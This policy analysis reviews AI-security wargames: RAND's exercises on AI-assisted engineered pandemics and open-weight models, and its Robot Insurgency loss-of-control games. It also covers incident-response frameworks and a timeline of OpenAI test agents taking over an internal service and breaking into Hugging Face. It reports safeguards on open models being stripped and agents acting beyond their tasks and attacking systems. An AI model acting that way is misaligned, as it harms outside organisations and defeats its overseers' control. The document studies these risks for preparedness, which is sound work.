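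The group also plans its own small exercise. Participants will all look at the same test result and decide what it means for a model's safeguards and release. The organisers will then try to find out whether people disagree because they read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers or accept different levels of risk. The Munich report seldom separates these reasons, which makes the disagreements it records harder to act on.

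As of late October 2026, no government body appears to have created the official forum that participants wanted. The UN's disarmament research institute announced a forum on AI and international security that month, but WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) describes an agenda about military AI and armed groups, with no mention of biology. Reform of the Biological Weapons Convention is slow because its members decide by consensus. At the 2026 Munich conference, NTI (2026) hosted a discussion on modernising the convention ahead of a review conference in 2027.

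National institutes have made more progress, though governments had begun to create them before the exercise. Ten countries and the EU made initial commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

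In October 2026 the British government announced extra money for its AI Security Institute and a separate AI Biosecurity Lab (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the government text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. These tasks match the recommendation on using AI for defence, but safeguards on design tools, which took up most of the Munich commission's time, are left to other institutions.

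## RAND's Viral Uplift games and the case of an open-weight model

In Munich, participants mostly discussed an engineered pandemic as private experts. In RAND's ten Viral Uplift games, 119 participants faced a similar emergency in cabinet-level roles. In this field, "uplift" means how much more someone can do with an AI model than without it.

Shenk and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. The games use the two-turn Day After format, in which players advise the president as a committee, with options from the committee's staff.

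In the story, the committee faces two problems that call for conflicting responses. Officials want to contain the pandemic by sharing what they know about the virus with laboratories and vaccine makers everywhere, but they also want to slow the race by keeping much of that information secret.

### Four judgments behind the advice

Shenk and colleagues found that players' recommendations consistently depended on how they judged four issues.

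One question was whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats. If it only makes existing attackers somewhat more effective, a government can mostly do more of what it already does against them. If it brings in new attackers or new kinds of weapon, existing defences may target the wrong threats. Choosing between the two may be hard. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that harm in biology requires physical work, so dangerous capability will probably appear along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single clear threshold.

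Players also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or target particular actors. An article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) argues for concentrating intelligence and defences on a few capable and motivated states, because real-world testing and delivery are still the biggest obstacles to a weapon. That approach offers less protection against an unnoticed group or an accident than against adversaries whom agencies already watch.

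The third issue, deterrence and escalation, was what another state would have to do before the United States threatened or acted against it. Downloading a model is an implausible trigger, since thousands of people might do it for ordinary reasons, but waiting for an attack would be too late to deter it. A threat also has little effect unless the government can prove who was responsible. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) is named for another approach, in which a country gives an attacker less to gain by being able to contain an outbreak quickly.

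Finally, players weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. This trade-off is unusually direct in a pandemic, because researchers trying to make a vaccine may be using the same tools the committee wants to restrict.

Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to acquire. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, and a way to monitor the spread of the means to make biological weapons. Surveillance is a sensible first choice for a government that can't settle the four judgments, because it also detects natural outbreaks and works the same way whichever model the attacker used.

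### When nobody can withdraw the model

RAND's summary of the games doesn't specify whether the model behind the virus was open-weight. The answer would change much of the committee's advice, especially on whether to restrict models.

If a closed model is misused, officials can call the company that runs it. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the users had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban or logs to read, and releasing a safer version, even the next day, would not have disabled the old copies.

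Officials also cannot count on an open-weight model's built-in safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says RAND researchers tested several of these models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She would like safeguards that survive tampering, but is unsure whether anyone will manage to build them.

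Many people, however, use open-weight models through companies that run them on rented computers. These companies may keep logs and can close accounts, so officials need to find out where the copy ran before they conclude that nobody can help.

Organisers could test how much this matters by running RAND's story with a closed model for some groups and an open-weight model for others, and changing nothing else. In both versions, the committee asks the developer to cut off the user and hand over the records. The company can do this within the hour if the model is closed, but if the model is open-weight, the company replies that 40,000 people have downloaded it and that it doesn't know who they are. Because the groups contain different people, one pair of runs would prove little, but several pairs could show which recommendations depend on the developer's power to intervene.

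*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent for this in exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Their second turn introduced a rival open-weight model, which removed the leverage players had used in the first. However, that scenario was about cyberattacks, and software can often be patched faster than a population can be vaccinated.

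### A decision tree for officials

For the open-weight version, the control team could prepare the following questions. In a real crisis, several agencies would work on them at once, but a fixed order helps notetakers see where a group gets stuck.

1. Did the user run the model through a company's service? If so, ask that company for its logs and have it suspend the account. If the copy ran on a private machine, don't spend the first hour negotiating with the developer.
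2. Has the model been public for hours or for months? In the first few hours, removing it from hosting sites might keep the number of copies small. After months, removal is mostly a gesture.
3. Is anyone ill? If so, surveillance and treatment come first, and the question of who made the virus can wait. If not, the best remaining chance is to find the people involved or stop them getting materials.
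4. Do investigators know who was responsible? If they do, police can secure the laboratory, or diplomats can confront the state concerned. If they don't, officials should preserve samples and records and avoid accusing anyone.
5. Could somebody else do the same with another copy? If so, other governments need a warning, even though a careless warning would tell would-be attackers which model to download.

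Each branch leads to a measure that someone must have the power to take. The times below are rough planning values, which organisers should check with the participating agencies.

| Measure | Who holds the power | How fast it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | The site's owner; a government only where the law lets it give the order | Hours | Copies already downloaded keep working |
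| DNA-synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order, under national rules | The same day, for a suspicious order | Some companies don't screen, and the user may already have the material |
| Surveillance | Health ministries, with hospitals and local authorities | Days where a system exists, months where it doesn't | It finds an outbreak only after people are infected |
| Countermeasures | Health ministries, drug regulators and manufacturers | Days for stockpiled supplies, many months for a new vaccine | Production and distribution |
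| Intelligence | Police and intelligence agencies, sometimes with a court's permission | Hours to search a known suspect's premises, perhaps years to prove a case | The developer has no usage records to share |
| Warnings to other states | Foreign and health ministries | Hours | A detailed warning can spread dangerous information |

The quick measures have the least effect on the copies of the model and the virus already in circulation. Even if hosting sites and users deleted 99% of 40,000 copies, 400 would remain, and an attacker needs only one. A vaccine could change the course of the pandemic, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. A committee that meets the day after an outbreak can order a vaccine quickly only if an earlier government paid for the factories.

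Attribution can be slower still. The FBI did not close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, considers the United States better at attribution now but "still not fully ready" to establish who was behind the next attack. This difficulty weakens any deterrent threat players might make in the second turn, when they hear of states racing for the same weapon.

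Screening DNA orders is one of the few measures that could stop an attacker who already has a capable model. In November 2026, *Science* reported new American rules on such orders, and Homeland Security Newswire notes that biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise". The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for screening that adapts as threats change, which would be especially useful here because a check against known pathogens may miss a virus that an AI model has designed. Export controls might also help after a model's release, though Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that they work only at the right chokepoints.

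In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine ways to reduce the risk from various kinds of attacker, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra groups the defences into four layers: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and responding to and attributing an attack. An open-weight release removes much of the first layer and some of the third for that model, which strengthens the case for the other layers and for having people who know how to use them.

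The White House had built a team of as many as 30 such people by the end of President Biden's term, but staffing cuts early in the second Trump administration depleted its expertise, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By August 2026 the administration was working to strengthen biological safeguards again. An exercise that gives players well-prepared staff options will overstate how well a depleted office would perform, so organisers might run the first turn with only the staff actually in post.

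### How much AI helps an attacker

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome.

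This result is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025. It doesn't show that the models had no effect, because a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect when few people succeed. Suppose 5 of 76 novices succeed without a model and 10 of 77 succeed with one. The success rate roughly doubles, but chance alone could easily produce that gap.

A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio makes the result harder to apply to newer models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. If that advice contributed to the novices' failures, participants might do better in the same trial with a more accurate model. Better answers would not help much if the only obstacle were a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written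 instructions, which is often used to explain why novices fail. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants such trials to be repeatable and measured against meaningful baselines, with the necessary experts and test facilities in place before a crisis.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words much of the knowledge such a project needs. The case shows that a determined individual can overcome more than experts expect. But it involves chemistry, and one success is little evidence of how often people try and fail with living organisms.

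GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that currently make it very unlikely that one person or a tiny group could engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It proposes AI capability thresholds that could show when a barrier is weakening. The Belfer Center considers the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment a real but weakening obstacle. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself.

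How much of this applies to open-weight models depends on how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at four months in May 2026 (cited in *BioTIER*, 2026). With that gap, open models would have matched those in the trial by late 2025. The estimate is for general capability and may not hold for biology. Guerra's team found the open models it tested "quite comparable" to frontier models. CBS News reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, says its model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

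The hardware matters too, because someone who rents computers from a company is easier to trace than someone who runs a model at home. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. An exercise set 12 to 18 months ahead could therefore reasonably let its attackers run models nearly as good as today's best on their own machines.

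Developers' assessments of their own open models have been less alarming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the Beam model with twelve other open models and rated its effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", a rating that third-party evaluations supported. Such a comparison helps show what a new release would add to what anyone can already download, but it is less useful for judging the total risk. If each new model is only slightly better than those already available, every release may look harmless while attackers' options steadily improve.

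Beam's developers tested it with knowledge questions and with prompts from BioTIER, a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. Each test was a single exchange without tools, whereas a persistent user would ask follow-up questions and could connect the model to other software. A refusal score also means rather little for an open model if anyone can cheaply remove the refusals.

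Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a tougher test that came closer to what an attacker might do. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to the web. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as "High" risk. The result is more than a year old and applies to one model.

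Even good tests cover only part of the path to an attack. Guerra calls them snapshots because nobody can safely test the whole path. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that variable data and tacit laboratory skill make uplift hard to quantify. Overall, the evidence gives little support to a scenario in which a beginner downloads a model and causes a pandemic. The accident in RAND's scenario is more plausible if the people in the laboratory are trained scientists, and the ground truth should include that detail.

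### The dispute over open release

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the signatories argue that open models strengthen defence, increase transparency and let more people find and fix vulnerabilities.

A recent incident illustrates the defensive argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, the company's staff wanted AI help with the investigation. Safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. A public laboratory analysing a new virus could run into the same problem when it urgently needs help.

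Openness also lets independent researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. RAND could study how easily safeguards can be removed because it had the models to work with. Openness spreads power too, because if only a few companies control the best models, those companies and their governments can decide which hospitals, universities and countries may use them. A health ministry in a small state has good reason to want a model that no foreign supplier can switch off during a pandemic.

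The main argument for restriction is that a release is permanent, and a mistaken one may harm people in countries that had no say in it. Restriction also preserves usage records like those Anthropic used to find the misuse of Claude. Closed models can be tampered with too, as Guerra acknowledges, but a developer that learns of a weakness can fix it for everyone at once.

The companies' argument that open models help defenders is considerably weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, where most of their examples come from. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can often repair it within days. A scientist who designs a vaccine with such a model still has to test it, manufacture it and get it to people while the virus keeps spreading. But restriction may delay access only briefly. If one government blocks a release and developers elsewhere publish an equally capable model four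 months later, the benefit depends on what health services and DNA-synthesis companies do in those four months. A model-by-model approach seems the most defensible, with governments requiring worst-case biological testing before a release, holding back models that give substantial help with misuse, and leaving the rest open.

### Letting players reach either answer

An exercise on this subject is biased towards restriction from the start, because players see the harm from an open model but not its benefits, which are spread over thousands of laboratories outside the story. A fair scenario has to include some of those benefits.

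Organisers could add an inject in which a regional hospital is using the same open-weight model to analyse patient samples, because a closed model refuses its requests. If players order every hosting site to remove the model, the hospital loses the updates it needs. Another inject could report that a developer in a rival country plans to release a similar model in four months. The options staff give the committee should include intermediate steps, such as a delayed release or access for vetted laboratories, so that players don't have to choose between a ban and doing nothing.

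The part of the ground truth that needs the most care is how much the model helped the scientists. Organisers would nearly decide the debate in advance if they wrote either that the scientists could not have made the virus without the model or that it only saved them a few hours of reading. In turn 1, two briefers could give conflicting estimates, as real experts would. In turn 2, investigators could report in half of the runs that the model was decisive, and in the other half that it was marginal. Players who recommend the same policy in both versions must be relying on something other than uplift, and the notetaker should ask them what it is.

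The closing backcast should also be even-handed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* is a useful model because it considers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Players would first work out what might have happened if someone had blocked the release a year earlier. They would then work out what might have happened if the hospital and the national laboratory had spent a year depending entirely on closed models, and the supplier had refused them.

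## RAND's games on AI systems outside human control

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario leaves open at first whether anyone is behind the crisis, unlike the biological scenarios, in which a person or group was always responsible for the outbreak. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues reported the results that October.

The first turn begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody has established who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president.

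In the second turn, a week later in game time, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

### Attribution as a decision problem

In all four runs, players discussed who was most likely to be responsible, and their advice depended on the answer.

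| Suspected culprit | What players favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI system | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

A government could hardly do all of this at once. Smith and colleagues point out that it would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while seeking close Chinese help against a rogue agent. A wrong guess would also be hard to reverse, because Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a request for help that came a week after American forces had mobilised.

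Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, but the scenario library's no-regret rule is different because it excludes measures with severe side effects. For example, isolating a data centre may make sense whoever is behind the attack, but still cut off a hospital that depends on it.

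An invented example shows when such holding measures are enough. Suppose there are only two suspects, China and an AI system, and officials score the harm that would follow from each response from 0 to 10.

| Response | Harm if China did it | Harm if an AI system did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 2 | 10 |
| Lock down networks with China | 8 | 2 |
| Take only the holding measures and wait | 4 | 5 |

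If *p* is the probability that China did it, the expected harm is 10 − 8*p* for confrontation, 2 + 6*p* for a joint lockdown and 5 − *p* for waiting. A joint lockdown is best when *p* is below about 43%, confrontation is best when it is above about 71%, and waiting while investigating is best in between. At *p* = 50%, waiting has an expected harm of 4.5. Immediate and certain attribution would reduce this to 2, because officials could choose the right response.

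The result changes if the agents spread so quickly that the loss from waiting, when an AI system is responsible, is 8 rather than 5. Waiting is then never the best choice at any value of *p*, and officials would have to act on a guess. This is why the players asked for *rapid* attribution, and why an investigation that took six months to produce a reliable answer would have been of little use to them.

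Uncertainty about the culprit gave players a reason to hold back. But in every run they also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

To establish who was responsible, players wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. If an agent built by a Chinese company escaped by accident, investigators could correctly trace it to China, but the president could still be wrong to treat the attack as an act of war.

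### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues single out three things that players wanted most.

One was the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly. Players wanted experts who could study a captured copy of the agent, judge how dangerous it was, trace it and help to design countermeasures. They were unsure where to base these experts, because many work for AI companies. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. A standing partnership with AI companies would help, although the company that knows most about an agent may be the one that built it, and would then have an interest in the investigation's outcome.

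Players also wanted infrastructure that could withstand the attack, with backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. Nearly everything players recommended in the second turn required coordination with companies, allies and the public, which they could barely have started without a trusted way to communicate.

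The third need was a response plan written before the crisis. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machinery but questioned whether the government could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors because they had nothing better. Many of the robots might also be imported, and officials would then need help from foreign manufacturers.

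Some of the players' wishes conflict, and a plan would have to settle which ones take priority. In every run, some players wanted to keep AI research going through the crisis because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. A broad shutdown of data centres would switch off the computers needed for that defence. Players also wanted ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the chaos, and a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue agent. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

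Players' ideas for a counterattack on the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Such a broad range suggests that they had little planning to draw on.

The games don't show that the three capabilities players wished for would have resolved the crisis. The organisers have proposed giving future players rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure to see how much it helps. That comparison would be much stronger evidence than a list of what players wanted.

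### What recurs in other scenarios

The four Robot Insurgency games all used the same scenario, so their results may reflect that scenario more than how governments behave. RAND's synthesis on loss of control, published in October 2026, draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. These games used five other scenarios: two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and three called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society.

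The synthesis covers a period in which technical control, economic stability and "social legitimacy" (the public's acceptance of those in charge) might collapse together. This is much wider than the Robot Insurgency problem. If a cabinet has lost public trust, people may ignore its order to disconnect their machines, even if the order is technically sound.

Players in all five scenarios identified capabilities and playbooks they would need. This is weak evidence by itself, since RAND's notetakers listen for these things in every game. The evidence is stronger when players in very different crises name the same ones, and RAND's other reports allow a rough comparison.

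RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes the same problem of slow attribution in seven games in which China exploits American anger over AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. The published outline of the scenario doesn't include a rogue AI agent, so the problem evidently can arise without one. The recommendations are also familiar: rapid attribution, clear authorities, and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

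Governments also depend on AI companies in scenarios that involve no attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on what developers report. It also calls for playbooks on dealing with dominant AI firms, from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention. Like the synthesis on loss of control, it covers 26 games. Both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so some games may appear in both.

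The differences between the games make it hard to write a single plan. In Robot Insurgency, a government may need China's help within days. In Societal Warfare, China is the attacker, and in the economic games it is a competitor whose progress makes it harder for the United States to slow down. The games also call for different tools. Players in the economic games worried about lost jobs and shrinking tax revenue. To address these problems, RAND recommends labour-market monitoring and emergency fiscal measures authorised in advance. These measures would not stop an AI agent, but they might determine whether the public still trusted the people trying to stop it.

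### What a response plan contains

The players asked for a plan but did not have to write one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets out what governments and companies would need for detection, escalation and containment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) does not cover detection, but gives more detail on what happens after it. The following outline draws on both papers.

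| Function | What the plan must settle | Who decides or acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | What counts as loss of control, and who must report it | Governments set criteria with developers, and developers monitor their systems | Experts disagree about the warning signs, and a model may behave differently in a test |
| Escalation | When an incident becomes an emergency | Developers alert the government, which decides whether to treat it as an emergency | No clear thresholds exist |
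| Containment | Which systems to restrict | The operator for one site, national authorities for wider restrictions, the highest political level for a general shutdown | It may fail if the AI system already controls substantial resources |
| Neutralisation | How to establish that the threat has gone | Technical experts, before officials lift restrictions | The same system may start again afterwards |
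| Recovery | What to restore, in which order | Operators and governments | The response itself may have done great damage |

Gruetzemacher separates neutralisation from containment because an AI system may still exist after it is contained. Containment limits what the system can do by restricting the infrastructure it depends on. If officials lift the restrictions too early, they face the original problem again.

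He then divides incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against human control, and accidental ones, such as a chain reaction between automated systems that moves too fast for people to follow. Because an adversarial system adapts, he wants a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which needs higher authority than the last and stays in force until experts verify that the threat is over. For accidents, he prefers circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that are set up in advance and can be reset quickly. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast.

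How far either method may go depends on the severity of the incident. In Gruetzemacher's Class 0, the response affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing groups of data centres or cutting parts of a network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown that could include electricity. It might harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control completely.

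The scheme works best when officials already know what kind of incident they face. They don't know this in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, and the framework covers neither detection nor verification. A circuit-breaker partly avoids this problem because it responds to what a system does, regardless of the cause. But Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would be catastrophic. The hardest case is therefore an incident that looks very severe but has an unclear cause. A plan for that case can do little more than specify who decides and what evidence they should see first.

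The United States has since produced something closer to a manual, though it is for organisations that train and evaluate advanced AI rather than for the cabinet. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued this guidance in October 2026, according to the Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under the guidance, organisations should find the root cause of an incident as well as fix the weakness the agent used, and test beforehand how they would return to normal operation. The guidance mostly gathers existing security practices into a checklist. It could help companies alert the government earlier and with better information, but officials would still need their own plan for responding.

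### Agents everywhere, or a weak signal

By the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the agents have spread nearly everywhere in the world, even if players recommended isolating data centres in the first. Many players concluded that an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue agent was responsible, because it had already spread so far. That conclusion follows largely from the scenario, so it shouldn't count as evidence that governments would be helpless against a real loss of control.

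Such an opening is useful because it reveals needs that a milder crisis would hide, such as a way to communicate when the telephone network can't be trusted. In Gruetzemacher's terms, a story in which nobody can regain control is an argument for resilience, meaning investments that make such a situation less likely or limit the harm from a shutdown. But this opening is a poor test of whether a government would notice trouble early, because the players arrive after every warning has been missed.

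*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, describes a simulation held on 8 April 2025 alongside a conference in Washington. The simulation opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later developments included signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had reached AGI. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors including China.

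Participants had to decide how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, and where the legal and ethical limits lay. Peter Huang, who took part, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. It also seemed impossible to him to write one that covered every threat, which is a reason not to respond to each exercise by requesting a longer document. The institute concluded that current crisis response models may not suit fast and ambiguous AI threats. The support for that conclusion is modest, because it comes from a single workshop whose published account gives participants' questions but not their decisions.

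The two kinds of opening could be combined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a graded scale from deviation through bounded to strict loss of control. Organisers could write one ground truth and start different groups at different points on this scale. A group that starts with a deviation would have to decide whether to believe a report, while a group that starts with a bounded loss of control would have to decide whether to take over the matter from the company. Robot Insurgency's second turn could serve as the last starting point.

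Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026) describes a good trigger for the earliest opening to an exercise. An operator orders a military logistics system to stop redirecting shipments, and the main screen confirms the order, but a secondary agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article argues that control of an operation has failed if the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions in the time available, whether or not the system intended to defy them. Officials can observe this failure without determining what the system was trying to do. The exercise would test how long the operator takes to notice, whom the operator then tells, and whether that person has any authority to act.

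A weak-signal exercise also needs false alarms. If the odd report always turns out to be the start of a catastrophe, players will learn to escalate everything. Suppose a government receives 200 such reports a year and only two are serious. If its staff escalate 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the others, they will escalate about 22, of which about 20 will be false alarms. After that many, a minister may take the next report less seriously. Somani and colleagues ask for clear escalation thresholds, and organisers could test a threshold by making the signal harmless in half of the runs.

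### The objection that this is science fiction

Some experts think the premise is too remote to deserve officials' time. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher at SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on advanced risks, finds some of the apocalyptic warnings closer to science fiction, according to Таралеж's *Може ли изкуственият интелект да излезе извън контрол?* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of an Associated Press report. Other specialists quoted there say it would be hard for anything to take over the whole internet because it consists of many different systems with many different owners. But the article also notes that past software failures have brought down services worldwide because so many depended on a few suppliers.

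The analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed sharply, and some called the runaway scenario vague and far-fetched, as The Pulse of NH's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports. The International AI Safety Report, a large international expert assessment, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in 2026, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some of the disagreement arises because other people use the term for much smaller events. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* (2026), says significant loss-of-control events are already happening and gives the Hugging Face break-in as his example.

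RAND itself has published reasons for caution. In a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, its researchers listed four things an AI system would need: the aim of causing extinction, connections to key machinery, the ability to survive without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Players of Robot Insurgency have to believe much less, but the point about maintenance still applies. Agents that damage the power supply also threaten the data centres they run on, so a sceptical player could fairly ask the briefing expert who is maintaining the electricity supply.

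The organisers reply that they are not forecasting. Girven describes preparedness as a discipline to practise in advance, and sees the games as a source of feedback in a policy area that is still largely speculative. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to "lean into" loss of control. They accept that nobody knows what form it might take, but consider the possible harm large enough to justify the effort. AI companies defend their own exercises in a similar way. OpenAI told Axios that its scenarios are "not treated as inevitable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (2026).

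Others think the critics underestimate the danger. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says two main elements were missing, because the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Despite these large differences, the incident makes the first turn of Robot Insurgency, in which agents attack systems that nobody told them to attack, considerably easier to believe. It lends much less support to the second turn, which requires agents to persist around the world against governments trying to stop them.

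Because ministers can spare few days for exercises, "We aren't predicting" is also an incomplete defence of the scenario. How plausible it needs to be depends on what officials intend to do with the findings. Rapid attribution, trusted communications and backups for essential services would be valuable after an ordinary cyberattack by a hostile state, so a government can justify them even if it thinks a robot insurgency will never happen. The case for electromagnetic weapons against rogue agents, or for rules of engagement with them, rests almost entirely on the second turn. Officials would need better evidence that something like the events of that turn could occur before adopting either.

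## The agent incidents of 2026 as an unplanned test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into outside systems. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Another entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither incident was close to the worldwide emergency in Robot Insurgency, and OpenAI says the agents were only trying to complete the tasks it had given them. But the games begin with officials already assembled and briefed, and these two cases show how long it can take to assemble and brief them.

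### Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives Hugging Face's own time for the end of the attack.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents that are exchanging messages through an internal software service; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Some OpenAI staff |
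| 5 July | A second alert shows that agents have taken control of that service, and OpenAI takes it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face cuts off their access on the 13th | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without being able to name the culprit | The public |
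| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside reviewers publish their reports | The public |

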